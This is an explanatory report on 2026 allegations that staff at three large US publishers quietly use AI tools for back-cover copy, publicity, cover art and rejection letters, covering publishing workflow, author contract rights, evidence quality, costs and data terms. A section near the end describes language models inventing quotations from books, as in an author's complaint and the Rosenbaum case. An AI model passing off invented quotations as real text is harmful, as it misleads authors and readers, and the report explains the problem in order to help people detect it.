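# Undisclosed AI use in book publicity, back-cover copy and artwork at three major publishers

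## Who writes a book's cover text and chooses its artwork

A novelist normally writes the text of the book, and the publisher produces nearly everything around it: the back-cover description, the cover picture, the press release and the advertisements. According to *Grandes editoriales de Estados Unidos usan IA en secreto* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, the magazine WIRED reported in October 2026 that employees of three large American publishers, HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette, do some of this work with AI tools without telling the authors. How far that departs from ordinary practice depends on who did the work before and how much of it authors could see or refuse.

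### The Big Five

All three companies belong to the "Big Five", the largest US publishers of trade books, which are books for general readers. The other two are Penguin Random House and Macmillan. The five held nearly 60 per cent of the American trade market in 2021, according to *United States v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA* (2022), the ruling in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster. The investment firm KKR now owns Simon & Schuster.

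Their share of the bestseller lists is larger. In 2025 Penguin Random House took 38 per cent of the hardcover places, Simon & Schuster 13 per cent, Hachette 12, Macmillan 10 and HarperCollins 9, according to Publishers Weekly's *Ranking the Bestselling Adult Publishers* (2026). The three publishers in the WIRED report together had 34 per cent, slightly less than Penguin Random House alone.

The label "Big Five" is becoming less accurate. Sourcebooks has overtaken Macmillan in print copies sold, according to *Sourcebooks Cracks the Big Five* (Hershberger, 2025), although Macmillan is still considerably larger overall. *They Don't Call Them the Big Five for Nothing* (Publishers Weekly, 2025) reports that Penguin Random House owns most of Sourcebooks but that the two companies operate separately.

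Each of the five publishers has many imprints, which are brand names for editorial groups. At the time of the 2022 ruling, Penguin Random House had close to a hundred in the US and Simon & Schuster around fifty. Editors at each imprint choose the manuscripts and work with the authors, so a statement about what "Simon & Schuster" does may be true of only some of its imprints.

The publisher pays the author an advance on future royalties in return for the right to publish the book. It then edits, designs, prints, distributes and promotes it. A literary agent usually negotiates the deal, typically for 15 per cent of the advance, and continues to represent the author while the publisher produces the book.

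### One novel, from manuscript to publication day

A first novel that a publisher accepts in April 2026 would typically come out around October 2027. The commentary in the Authors Guild's *Model Trade Book Contract*, a template from an American writers' organisation, gives 12 to 18 months as the standard range, with 18 months far more typical.

*How PRH Turns Your Manuscript into a Printed Book* (Bethea, 2023) explains Penguin Random House's production process to its authors. Penguin Random House is not one of the three publishers in the WIRED report, so their practice may not be the same. The article describes copyediting, usually by a freelancer, followed by typesetting and several rounds of proofs. The author reviews the copyeditor's changes and reads the first proofs, and so should have a chance to stop any sentence of the novel itself from being printed.

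The cover is designed in a separate process, which Ramondo (2019) describes in *The Ins and Outs of Cover Design* from the perspective of a creative director at Penguin. At a weekly meeting of ten to thirty people from the editorial, art, marketing and publicity departments, the editor briefs the designers on the plot, the genre, the likely readers and any preferences the author has mentioned. The art department then decides whether to design the cover in-house or hire a freelance designer, illustrator, photographer or letterer. Designers research styles, make sketches and present, ideally, four to ten concepts at the meeting. The group picks one, asks for changes or restarts the process, which can go on for weeks.

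The cover goes to the author and agent only after the team agrees on it. Practice at Doubleday, another Penguin Random House imprint, is similar. In Literary Hub's *Secrets of the Designer*, the art director Emily Mahon tells the agent Alia Hanna Habib that she shows five or six options to the editor and publisher, who narrow them down. Habib adds that authors often choose between two or three. About one author in ten supplies a mood board, a set of images that suggests a style, before the designer starts. The rest have little say until most of the options have been ruled out.

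The author and agent can still object to the cover. Nathan Bransford (2021), a former literary agent, says it comes with a message that roughly means the publisher loves it and they should too. If they don't, the process begins again, at some expense and with much less enthusiasm. A cover they accept must still get through the sales department, whose reaction can lead to further changes. The imaginary novel's cover should be final between January and April 2027, since Penguin Random House's *Updated Author Portal Resource* (2021) puts the final design six to nine months before the book goes on sale.

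Back-cover copy is the publisher's description of a book, which also appears on the jacket flaps and shop pages. Editors used to write it. By 2016, many divisions of Penguin Random House had specialists who wrote only this copy, working with marketers, editors and authors, according to *The Evolution of Copy in Marketing Your Book* (Stamper-Halpin, 2016). Some version has to be ready about nine months before publication, when online shops begin taking orders. For this novel, that is January 2027.

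Authors' contributions to cover text vary a great deal. The novelist Fallis writes back-cover copy jointly with the editor, who often drafts it first because an editor can read the story fresh and its author can't (*Just how important is back cover copy?*). The non-fiction author Bernoff has several times found the publisher's flap copy slightly off and sent back 300 words to replace it, which the publisher has used (*Why you should draft copy for your book publicist*). Both are experienced authors who saw a draft while there was time to change it.

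The production routine does not guarantee every author a chance to see the cover text. In Bethea's account, designers put the copyedited text into a single file with the front cover, back cover and spine, which then goes for approval to the editor, the production editor, the managing editor and anyone else the imprint names. Bethea does not list the author here, but does include the author among the people whose concerns count when a designer lays out the inside pages. An editor may well have sent the author the back-cover copy earlier, but the file can go forward even if that hasn't happened.

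Publishers can change a book's description on retailers' sites at any time, so an author who liked the text on the jacket may later find a different description online. According to Stamper-Halpin, staff at the imprint Viking tested several descriptions of one book on social media to find the one that drew the most response.

Authors do much of the work of obtaining endorsements, which are quotations from named people praising the book. In Lerner Books' *Publishing and Publicity Timeline*, the author and editor request them nine months before publication. According to The Bookseller's *To blurb or not to blurb* (2025), the job typically falls to authors, and editors ask them early on "who they know". Simon & Schuster's flagship imprint stopped requiring endorsements in 2025. Its publisher, Manning, argued in *Why Simon & Schuster's Flagship Imprint Won't Require Blurbs Anymore* that authors,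 agents and editors all had better uses for the time.

Publicity material comes last and includes press releases, emails pitching the book to journalists, advertisements, and social media posts and videos. A publicist on the publisher's staff writes the press release and the pitches. In *A Day in the Life of a Book Publicist* (Bowen, 2025), one Penguin Random House publicist usually meets authors four to five months before publication, and another starts six to eight months before. On that timing, the imaginary novelist would get a first call between February and June 2027. The author fills in a questionnaire, hears the plans, and may offer anecdotes or background for the publicist to use. The press release goes out with finished copies about four weeks before publication.

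These publicists describe telling authors which journalists have responded, but none mentions showing an author a pitch before sending it. That is unsurprising, since one of them, an assistant at Random House, spends a large part of each day pitching several books at once, and clearing every email with the book's author would be slow. An author is probably less likely to read the pitch email than anything else the publisher writes about the book.

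### Two meanings of "blurb"

In publishing, "blurb" can mean either an endorsement or back-cover copy, so a summary of the WIRED report that uses the word without explanation can mislead. In MPR News' *Forget the book, have you read this irresistible story on blurbs?* (2015), it means only a signed endorsement from a fellow writer or a celebrity. In Writer's Digest's *10 Things a Publishing Copywriter Discovered About Book Blurbs*, it means the publisher's own text, such as the hundred blurbs the Italian writer Roberto Calasso collected from those he wrote for his own firm, Adelphi. Literary agents also use the word for the short description of a book in an author's letter to an agent, which is the sense Faust (2019) uses most often in *The Definition of "Blurb"*.

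The uses of AI that Infobae lists include *textos de contratapa* (literally "back-cover texts"), emails to agents and marketing material. They do not include fake endorsements, which would be a more serious charge. Back-cover copy is unsigned, and most readers would guess that the publisher wrote it to sell the book. An endorsement is one person's opinion, so a publisher that printed a chatbot's praise under a novelist's name without the novelist's agreement would be inventing that person's opinion.

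### Consultation and approval

The publisher decides how a book looks and how to describe it, unless the author negotiates better terms. Most contracts let the publisher issue the book "in a style, manner, and price" of its choosing, according to the Authors Guild's *Negotiating a Book Contract* (2022), whose advice dates from about 2013. Even the Guild's current model contract, drafted for authors, leaves the jacket, cover and package to the publisher. However, the Guild now adds an AI clause, which limits how a publisher or an author may use AI on a book.

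Authors and agents can ask for a right to be consulted or a right to approve. Consultation obliges the publisher to show the author the cover and hear their opinion, but the publisher can overrule them. Approval lets the author refuse the cover. An agent at the Nelson Literary Agency reports that consultation on both the cover and its copy is usually not hard to get, and that publishers reserve approval for a few superstar authors. Habib is slightly more hopeful, saying that many contracts provide for "meaningful consultation" on the jacket and some for approval. The word "meaningful" presumably makes it harder for the publisher to send over a finished jacket as a formality, but the publisher still makes the final decision.

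The right of approval is also limited. The Guild advises that publishers who grant it will probably insist that the author may not withhold approval unreasonably or delay it. An author with that clause could not refuse a cover just because they disliked the colour.

A contract can give the author approval over the title but only consultation over the cover design and cover copy, according to *Contracts in Publishing* (2024), a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The guide describes sharing drafts of advertisements and other marketing material with the author as best practice, which falls short of a duty. Authors are therefore likely to have the weakest claim over the publicity text they see least.

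In practice, authors get their way more often than these terms suggest. Publishers want authors to promote their books, and Habib points out that authors are less keen to promote a cover they do not want to share. Ramondo describes getting the author's and agent's approval as an ordinary step, whatever the contract provides. But consultation and approval, formal or informal, apply to the finished jacket or cover text. An author can object to a picture on the cover but, under the usual contract wording, has no right to learn how it was made.

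### The AI tools

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a product that lets people give such a model instructions. A publicist might paste in a synopsis and ask for a press release. An image generator makes a picture from a written description or another picture. Page One Media's *How AI is Changing Publishing and Book Promotion* notes that design programs such as Photoshop and Canva now have AI built in, so staff do not always need a separate product to use it.

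An enterprise licence is a company-wide subscription to an AI tool, with its own terms on storing data and using it to train future models. Those terms matter most when someone uploads an unpublished manuscript. If an employee uploads one from a personal account, that account's terms apply instead.

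## What the October 2026 report said and how well it is supported

WIRED had published its article by 10 October 2026, when Infobae summarised it in Spanish. WIRED interviewed more than two dozen publishing workers, who asked for anonymity to protect their jobs. The fullest account in English is *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny. The workers said that the three companies use chatbots to help write cover text, publicity and emails to literary agents, and also use AI in cover design. They said that executives often ask for this, and that the publishers neither tell the public nor get authors' consent.

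The summaries differ slightly on what the tools produce. Infobae also lists advertising videos. In *AI*, a post in a technology newsletter, Parekh (2026) lists publicity and back-cover copy among the most common uses but mentions only "some cover art". None of the summaries gives a figure for any of these uses.

In June 2025 more than 70 authors, including Dennis Lehane and Lauren Groff, published an open letter asking the Big Five publishers to promise never to release books created by machines. They also asked publishers not to replace staff with AI, wholly or partly, according to Disassociated's *Limit AI use Colleen Hoover, Dennis Lehane, others, ask book publishers* (2025). More than 1,100 people signed the accompanying petition within a day, according to Michigan Public (2025). The three companies therefore had good reason to expect that authors would want to know about AI use in the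 publicity for their books.

### HarperCollins

A current HarperCollins employee told WIRED that senior leaders had bought Claude licences months earlier and then realised they did not know how to use them. Staff said the company had also bought licences for ChatGPT and for Jasper, a marketing platform advertised as able to run campaigns from start to finish.

HarperCollins then made dozens of junior and senior employees "AI Champions" and asked them to brainstorm uses for the tools in monthly sessions. Staff described themselves as "voluntold", meaning they were given the job without really being asked. If this account is right, the company bought the tools before deciding how to use them, and at first it may have had no settled list of uses to disclose to authors.

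At one of these sessions in spring 2026, some employees raised legal, ethical and environmental concerns about AI. One attendee said the session's leader dismissed these as "the cost of doing business". Infobae also quotes an employee, possibly the same person, who called the answer a slap in the face.

According to one source, several editors asked whether they could put whole manuscripts into an "open-loop" AI tool, which Parekh takes to mean a public chatbot. The company's lawyers told them not to. This suggests that HarperCollins restricts what staff can do with an author's unpublished work. It is unclear whether anyone had pasted in a manuscript before asking, or whether staff may use manuscripts with the tools the company has licensed.

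HarperCollins did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment, so everything reported about the company comes from anonymous employees. Its silence is not evidence for or against what they said, because a company can have many reasons for not answering a reporter.

### Simon & Schuster

Simon & Schuster staff say the company held a contest in May 2024 for the best use of AI, with a $10,000 prize. They also described a more recent workshop with OpenAI representatives, where recommended uses of ChatGPT included writing emails to literary agents. One employee said the company has since "rolled back some of the AI-pushing" because staff kept complaining about it at company-wide meetings.

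Wibke Grutjen, the company's global chief marketing and communications officer, told WIRED that staff "across all functions" can use "a limited number of enterprise-level AI tools", that nobody has to use them, and that the company prohibits any AI tool "that has not been vetted and approved".

"All functions" must include publicity, marketing and design, so the people who write back-cover copy and commission covers have approved AI tools available. Grutjen's reported remarks do not cover what these employees use the tools for, or whether anyone tells the author. The remarks also do not contradict the staff account, because a contest and a workshop encourage employees to use AI without requiring it, and an employer that had retreated after complaints would probably describe its tools as optional.

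### The Skan AI dispute

A separate dispute began at Simon & Schuster shortly before WIRED published, when employees heard that the company, "at the apparent urging of" its owner, KKR, was running a trial with Skan AI, whose software records how people work. Employees began collecting signatures on an open letter to the chief executive, Greg Greeley, expressing "strong opposition" and asking him to commit to keeping Skan AI "or other similar software" out of the company's workflows. Many feared that the software would watch them and then help the company replace them.

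Both fears have some basis in the way Skan AI sells its products. Skan AI describes a program that "works silently in the background", recording how teams complete their tasks. The trade site TechIntelPro, in *Skan AI's Agentic Process Automation Manifesto*, describes the platform as following every click and keystroke. "Automation discovery" is the firm's term for using those recordings to decide which tasks to automate and estimate how much that would save. The firm also offers to use the recorded sequences of actions to train AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

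Skan AI's *The Enterprise Work Context Platform* addresses privacy by saying that raw screens and records never leave the customer's own systems. That would reassure a publisher worried about leaks, but it would do less to reassure an employee worried about the publisher seeing that data.

Greeley had become chief executive earlier in 2026 after a career that included nearly twenty years at Amazon. A spokesman told AP it was the first time in memory that the company had hired a chief executive from outside, according to *Simon & Schuster names former Amazon executive Greg Greeley as CEO* (2026). On 6 October Greeley sent staff a memo. An AI detector later flagged part of it as machine-written. Greeley confirmed an "early-stage exploration" of a Skan AI product called Blueprint but said the company had not decided to use that or any other "productivity-monitoring or workflow-analysis tool".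 He said he had seen none of the materials about it until employees' concerns reached him the day before.

Blueprint is less clearly a monitoring tool than the letter might suggest. Skan AI markets it to executives and boards as a map of where AI would be useful across a company, with estimates of the value in dollars. The recording engine is a separate product, which the firm says about 99 per cent of its customers use (*Skan Intelligence*). But the firm also says all its products use a single model of a company's operations, built by observing those operations, so Blueprint probably needs some recording too. Greeley's wording groups it with monitoring tools.

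Employees described a trial, while Greeley described an exploration. The published accounts do not establish which word is more accurate, and none reports that the software recorded anyone at Simon & Schuster. The dispute has little to do with book covers or press releases, but it provides a partial check on WIRED's sources, because the chief executive confirmed in writing that the company was looking at a particular firm's software, as employees had heard.

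### Hachette

Much less detail has come out about Hachette. The summaries mention no contest, workshop or licence purchase there. Apart from the general claim about all three companies, they report one specific allegation, about rejection letters, and some expectations about a new executive.

The allegation began with literary agents, who told WIRED that earlier in 2026 they had started to suspect particular Big Five editors of using AI to write rejections. One agent said that colleagues had compared emails about different books from the same editors, and that all the emails had the usual marks of AI writing. Employees at Simon & Schuster, HarperCollins and Hachette said they believed the agents were right, which is weaker evidence than having seen an editor do it. Editors who reject many books may also repeat themselves without using AI.

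A Hachette spokesperson told WIRED that the company supports AI tools "for operational purposes" if they help its books find a larger audience. The spokesperson said it does "not support creative uses of AI", and counted messages to authors and partners among those uses.

It is hard to tell from Hachette's stated position whether back-cover copy counts as operational or creative. The copy helps a book reach readers, which would make it operational, but someone also has to write it, and many people would call that creative. An email to an agent seems more routine than a jacket or an advertisement, but if agents count as partners, an editor at Hachette who had a chatbot write a rejection letter would be going against the company's position. The spokesperson described what Hachette supports, which may not be what all its employees do.

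Other publishers have been similarly vague. *Dynamics of Power* (2026), an essay on a publishing-degree website, describes panels at the 2026 London Book Fair where publishers spoke of using AI for "non-creative" or "tedious" tasks. The essay raises the questions of which tasks qualify and who decides.

Hachette's position may also change. According to Infobae, Hachette employees expect the internal rules on AI to change under the new chief information officer, Carl Hixson. He was previously chief technology officer at SRMG, a media company backed by the Saudi state that has publicly adopted AI agents, but his previous job is weak evidence for the employees' prediction.

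### The follow-up of 28 October

WIRED published a second article on 28 October, this time drawing on authors as well as staff. According to a summary in The A.V. Club's *Read This*, bestselling authors, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, said that publishers' use of AI was damaging the relationship and making them consider other ways to publish. One said that marketing copy attributed invented quotations to their novel and that the publisher "gaslit" them when they complained. Others suspected that AI was behind marketing language or revisions that did not entirely make sense.

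One author asked why anyone would need a traditional publisher that handed everything over to a machine, since authors could do that themselves. Another was frustrated to see publishers collect large settlements from AI companies and then use AI for their own work. (Of the three publishers in the first article, only Hachette appears to be among those suing Meta.)

WIRED also spoke to employees at all of the Big Five this time, including Penguin Random House and Macmillan. Macmillan staff described a welcome party in 2024 for a chatbot called NOA. The company encouraged them to use it to set performance-review goals, write emails, do market research and brainstorm. One employee found it unhelpful and counterproductive. Macmillan eventually phased NOA out and, according to staff, is now trying to bring in Google's Gemini AI system.

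Kelly Collins, Macmillan's vice president of communications and community, replied that the company's leadership had issued no directives "to use Gemini for any part of the publishing process", including judging agents' submission letters. This rules out an order from leadership, but an employee could still use Gemini for any of this work by choice or because a manager suggested it.

Staff mostly described using NOA for office work, and the party for the chatbot is not evidence that Macmillan used it to write back-cover copy. The authors' experiences are more relevant to undisclosed use, but they inferred that AI had been used from problems they noticed in the text. Of those problems, only the invented quotations could be checked against the book, and the author who reported them has not been named.

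### Why staff use the tools and why they object

Some of the employees who spoke to WIRED use AI themselves, reluctantly, because layoffs have left them with more work. One said that large teams had shrunk to five or six people handling "double or triple the number of books". A publicist with that workload has less time to read each book, and so has more reason to let a chatbot draft the press release.

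The problem existed before the layoffs. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, points out in *Authors Guild Adds a New AI Clause to Their Model Contract* that sales, marketing and publicity staff cannot read every book their company handles. She thinks big publishers will inevitably use their own AI systems for all kinds of publishing tasks. She also says the executives she hears at industry events discuss AI dispassionately, as a tool that helps in particular situations. Her account is calmer than WIRED's article, though executives may well talk differently on stage than in budget meetings.

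The objections are partly about jobs, since an employee who finds a good use for Claude at a brainstorming session may be showing the company how to manage with fewer employees. Pay adds to the resentment, and several workers contrasted their salaries with the money spent on software licences. The average entry-level salary at New York publishers was $47,583 in 2023, according to WIRED figures cited by Infobae. IBTimes UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes* (2026) also lists copyright among the staff's worries. Friedman has noticed that people early in their careers are more likely to dislike AI.

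Dan Sinykin, whose book *Big Fiction* is about how conglomerates took over American publishing, told WIRED that executives at these companies have more in common with executives elsewhere than with their own editors and publicists. Sinykin thinks they are looking for profit and testing "what they can get away with before there's a revolt". This is an outsider's interpretation, and Sinykin did not claim to have seen any of it happen.

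### Responses since October

None of the three companies appears to have published a fuller answer since. Some agents have added AI clauses to contracts to keep manuscripts out of large language models. Emma Dries of Triangle House Literary, who used to work in editorial at HarperCollins and Penguin Random House, told WIRED that agents need publishers "to be clear about what is being used and when". Dries is one of the few critics named in the first article.

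*AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026), which the Authors Guild updated on 13 October, is mainly about the reverse situation, in which a publisher suspects an author of using AI. The Guild notes that publishers have cancelled several books over text that seemed to be AI-generated, and that many authors fear false accusations.

A day later, writers' organisations in five countries launched a voluntary charter that does concern companies' own use of AI. The Guild had helped to prepare it. Publishers, agents and others who sign it commit to being open about how they use AI, assessing the risks and respecting creators' rights. Despite the timing, the charter is unlikely to have been a reply to WIRED, because the organisations could hardly have drafted it in four days.

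Many British authors immediately objected to the charter because it accepted generative AI under some conditions, and the Society of Authors, one of its main backers, withdrew on 21 October (Solym, 2026, *Une charte pour encadrer l'IA ?*). The Society's chief executive, Anna Ganley, had written six days earlier that generative AI could never be used in a truly ethical way. Authors who share that view would consider a publisher's use of AI wrong even if the publisher disclosed it.

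### How strong the evidence is

Infobae, Bot Mutiny, Parekh and IBTimes UK all summarised the same WIRED article. Their agreement is good evidence of what WIRED published, but they add no first-hand sources for its claims. The table lists the sources for the main claims.

| Claim | Workers, agents or authors | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Simon & Schuster gives staff AI tools | Several workers | Confirms it; says use is optional |
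| Simon & Schuster looked at Skan AI's software | Several workers | Confirms "early-stage exploration" |
| Hachette allows some uses of AI | Workers, in general terms | Confirms it for "operational purposes" |
| Staff use AI for publicity and back-cover copy | Workers; no breakdown by company | No reported reply confirms or denies it |
| Staff use AI for some cover art | Workers; no breakdown by company | Hachette does "not support creative uses"; no specific reply from the others |
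| HarperCollins bought Claude, ChatGPT and Jasper licences | Several workers | No response |
| Simon & Schuster held a $10,000 AI contest | Several workers | No specific reply reported |
| Editors use AI for rejection letters | Agents suspect it; workers at all three companies believe it | Hachette does not support it; no specific reply from the others |
| HarperCollins lawyers barred pasting manuscripts into open tools | One source | No response |
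| A publisher's marketing copy misquoted a novel | One author | No reply reported |

The companies have confirmed that some of the tools exist and that staff are allowed to use them, but not that staff use them on cover text and artwork without disclosing it, which is the claim that matters most to authors.

The number of sources is respectable for a news story, but the summaries do not break it down by company. Twenty could have come from Simon & Schuster and two from Hachette, for example. People who dislike AI are also more likely to talk to a reporter about it, so their opinions may not be typical of their colleagues'. This matters less for their factual claims, especially those about their own work, because an employee who admits to reluctantly using a chatbot has little obvious reason to make it up.

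Other evidence makes the general claim easy to believe. In a 2025 survey by the Book Industry Study Group, a trade organisation, nearly half of book-industry professionals said they used AI tools for work, and 98 per cent reported significant concerns, according to Publishers Weekly. The founder of Shimmr AI, an AI advertising platform, told Fortune (2024) that more than 120 publishers had signed up by April 2024, including some of the Big Five. It would be surprising if nobody at three of the largest American publishers used AI for publicity.

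It is harder to establish whether publishers failed to tell authors. A publicist may know that a chatbot drafted a press release without knowing what the editor told the author. But none of the reported replies includes a claim that the company informs authors, which would have been the obvious thing to say if it were true. The most likely explanation is that these companies have no routine for telling authors, although some editors may do it anyway.

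The summaries do not name any book for which one of the three publishers used AI to make the cover or copy. They also do not give the number of affected titles or include any draft, prompt or design file that would link a particular jacket to a chatbot or image generator. So an author with one of these publishers cannot tell from the reporting whether their book is affected.

An earlier lawsuit is a reason for caution about individual covers. A plaintiff sued Hachette over new covers that he believed were unlicensed versions of his work. His original complaint mentioned AI only once, as one way the covers might have been made. The case got little press coverage, but what there was focused on AI, according to Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026). A court dismissed the case on ordinary copyright grounds.

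The October reporting has neither a named book nor a publisher's admission for any cover from HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster or Hachette. A later case at Tor, a Macmillan imprint, has both. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that Tor withdrew the cover of Ilona Andrews's *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* in November 2026 after confirming that the art involved generative AI. Two artists had warned about the art in Instagram comments. Both the author's contract and the art contract banned AI, so this looks like a breach of the rules rather than a publisher quietly using its own tools.

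## How a chatbot is used to write publicity and back-cover copy

A chatbot has no information about an unpublished novel except what someone gives it, so anyone using one to write back-cover copy first has to choose what source material to provide. That choice affects how accurate the copy is and how much of the author's unpublished work is shared outside the publisher.

### From source material to finished copy

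Staff might give the chatbot a synopsis, the author's questionnaire, copy from the author's earlier books, sales figures for similar titles, or a few chapters. Some upload the whole manuscript. Editors now routinely do this with ChatGPT and other chatbots to get instant plot summaries and market comparisons, according to a report in The Bookseller relayed by the newsletter AI Humanist. The literary agent Gordon Wise told The Bookseller that this was "not responsible behaviour" and that conversations around the London Book Fair suggested it had become common.

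That is one agent's impression, but others have described the same thing. In April the Authors Guild (2026) expressed concern about reports that publishing staff were uploading manuscripts to consumer AI systems, without the authors' permission, to get summaries, assessments and marketing copy. Writing for Page One Media in October, the publicist Sarah Russo also says some departments upload manuscripts, but points out that social media marketing doesn't require a book's full text.

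The employee then writes a prompt, the instruction that goes with the material. A useful prompt for back-cover copy would give the length, genre and likely readers, state how much of the plot to reveal, and include the copy from a few earlier jackets as models of style. Asking only for "a blurb" is riskier, because the word can mean either a description of the book or a quote praising it, and the chatbot could produce a made-up quote from an invented critic.

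A chatbot produces a draft in seconds or minutes. An employee can ask for five versions, keep the opening of one and the ending of another, and have the chatbot shorten the result. If the employee supplies only a synopsis, the draft can cover the plot, but it will probably match the tone of other books in the genre, because a synopsis contains little of the author's style.

A publicist might then ask the chatbot to turn 200 words of approved back-cover copy into a press release, a shop description with a stronger first sentence, a short pitch for podcast hosts and ten advertising headlines. Online shops also use keywords to help readers find books. Macmillan has said that it uses AI to assign these and to summarise documents, according to Forbes' *Zašto neki od najvećih izdavača zapošljavaju AI inžinjere*, an article in the magazine's Bosnian edition. A mistake in the original copy can spread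 to every version made from it. Several editors usually see a jacket before it goes to the printer, but a social media post may go out after one person has glanced at it.

Some products also send the text. Russo describes podcast-pitching platforms that build a list of shows, write the pitches and email them with little input from a publicist. Russo says journalists who used to get several hundred emails a day now get thousands and cannot read them all. Russo looks at the AI recommendations in Muck Rack, a database of journalists, but finds nine out of ten unsuitable.

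A publicity employee at one of the Big Five told WIRED that AI-written publicity was short-sighted because readers and journalists were unlikely to warm to it. *Ba nhà xuất bản hàng đầu thế giới ‘âm thầm’ dùng AI*, Znews' Vietnamese summary of the article, includes the quotation. Simon & Schuster's spokeswoman, Wibke Grutjen, took the opposite view of AI tools in general, saying they were meant to leave staff more time for creative work on authors' behalf. Both could be right if staff use the time saved on routine shop descriptions to write personal letters to reviewers, but teams as small as the ones staff described may just use it to produce more shop descriptions.

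Under Anthropic's commercial terms, customers are responsible for deciding when a person should review the output, and should not rely on factual statements in it without checking them independently. The summaries of WIRED's reporting do not describe how any of the three publishers reviews or checks chatbot output.

### What a draft costs

Suppose a publicist sends a model a 90,000-word novel and asks for 200 words of back-cover copy. AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, according to Puter's *Claude API Pricing*. The novel is about 120,000 tokens and the copy about 270. The table uses OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra, one of its flagship models, which is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

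| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the novel | 120,000 tokens at $10 per million | $1.20 |
| Receiving the copy | 270 tokens at $50 per million | $0.01 |
| An hour of entry-level staff time | $47,583 a year ÷ 2,080 hours | $22.88 |
| Reading the novel once | 6 hours at 250 words a minute | $137 |

The draft costs about as much as three minutes of the publicist's pay, based on the average entry-level salary for 2023 that WIRED cited. That salary doesn't include benefits or office costs, so the real difference in cost is larger.

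Other assumptions change the price without changing the comparison much. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol would cost about 24 cents. OpenAI doubles the input price for very long requests, which would raise the cost on Astra to about $2.40 if the novel counted as one. Customers also pay for the hidden reasoning that many models produce before they answer, but even 5,000 tokens of it would add only 25 cents. Anthropic's published discount price for reusing stored text implies a normal input price of $4 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, or 48 cents for the novel. That assumes the same token count, which may not hold because Anthropic has changed how its newer models split text into tokens. A publisher with an enterprise licence may pay by subscription instead.

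The copy is only 200 words long, so a chatbot can save the most time by replacing the reading of the book. A publicist who would have read the novel saves six hours, while one who would have worked from the editor's notes saves perhaps half an hour of writing. Sending the model a 500-word synopsis instead of the novel would cut the cost to about two cents, but saving a dollar is unlikely to affect the choice at a large publisher.

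Spending twenty minutes checking the draft against the book would cost about $7.60 in pay, roughly six times the price of the draft. Checking is also easy to skip when time is short. Znews reports that one employee told WIRED it was no wonder overworked staff cut corners, and blamed the company for forcing them to.

### How invented quotations get into marketing copy

The author who told WIRED about invented quotations in marketing copy felt "gaslit" by the publisher, a word that usually means being made to doubt what one knows to be true. The A.V. Club's summary does not name the book or the publisher, or report what the publisher said.

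A language model can easily invent a quotation from a book. It predicts the words inside quotation marks just as it predicts all the others. Without a search tool, it has no separate step for finding a passage in the book and copying it. Marketing copy often includes a striking line of dialogue, so the model is likely to produce one whether or not it appears in the novel.

When the model has the whole manuscript, it can reproduce a real sentence, though it may alter a word or join two sentences together. When it has only a summary, it can reproduce only the sentences quoted there. Suppose a synopsis says a widow learns that her brother set the fire, and the publicist asks for a memorable line from that scene. Unless the model declines, it will produce a line the author did not write, which will probably fit the scene well enough to fool anyone who hasn't read the book.

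Steven Rosenbaum had a similar problem with his non-fiction book *The Future of Truth*. In May 2026 the New York Times found that it contained quotations invented by AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*. Rosenbaum had openly used AI tools to organise research and to summarise documents and interviews. He told the Financial Times that in some cases the tools had turned the summaries into what looked like direct quotations, according to *FT*, a report on the interview by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The book had gone through several rounds of editing and checking. Marketing copy usually gets less scrutiny, and an employee who works from a colleague's AI-written summary may not know that its quotations need checking.

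The novelist's complaint could have an explanation other than AI. Publishers write cover text many months before publication, while the manuscript is still changing, so a publicist can accurately quote a line that the author or editor later cuts. A person can also misremember a sentence. The author would presumably recognise a line from an earlier draft, but comparing the copy with old versions of the manuscript would show whether the line was ever there.

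Searching the final text of the book for each quoted passage would catch most of these errors. Searching for four or five distinctive words at a time helps, because line breaks and different styles of quotation mark can prevent a full sentence from matching. A short program could do this for every piece of copy a publisher issues, without using AI. Asking the chatbot that wrote the copy whether its quotations are real is less reliable, because it can be wrong about that too.

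Choosing the quotations first would be even safer. The editor or author picks five lines from the book, and the publicist pastes them into the prompt with page numbers and tells the model to use no others. The publicist still has to search the book for each quotation, because the model may not follow the instruction. Endorsements and press reviews need a separate check against the original email or article, since they don't come from the book.

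A search cannot find a false statement outside quotation marks. If the copy calls the heroine a detective when she is a pathologist, or describes a bleak ending as hopeful, only someone who knows the book will notice. The author is the obvious person to check it, and reading 200 words takes about a minute.

### What happens to an uploaded manuscript

A model is less likely to invent a quotation if it has the manuscript, but that requires uploading it to an AI company. What the company may do with the manuscript depends mainly on the type of account.

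OpenAI may use prompts, answers and uploaded files from personal ChatGPT accounts to train its models unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out covers only new conversations. OpenAI says in guidance on its consumer services that authorised staff and outside contractors may read content for reasons such as investigating abuse, handling legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improving the models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", which would seem to include an unpublished novel by a bestselling author.

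Anthropic asks people with personal Claude accounts whether it may train on their chats. It introduced the choice in August 2025, and existing users had to choose in order to keep using Claude after 8 October (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). An editor may well have made that choice without thinking about manuscripts.

The main terms are as follows.

| Account | Training on uploads | Storage |
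|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Allowed unless the user opts out | Deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | The customer controls the period |
| Claude, personal | Only if the user allows it | Up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training; deleted chats go within 30 days |
| Claude for Work | Not by default | Until the customer deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |

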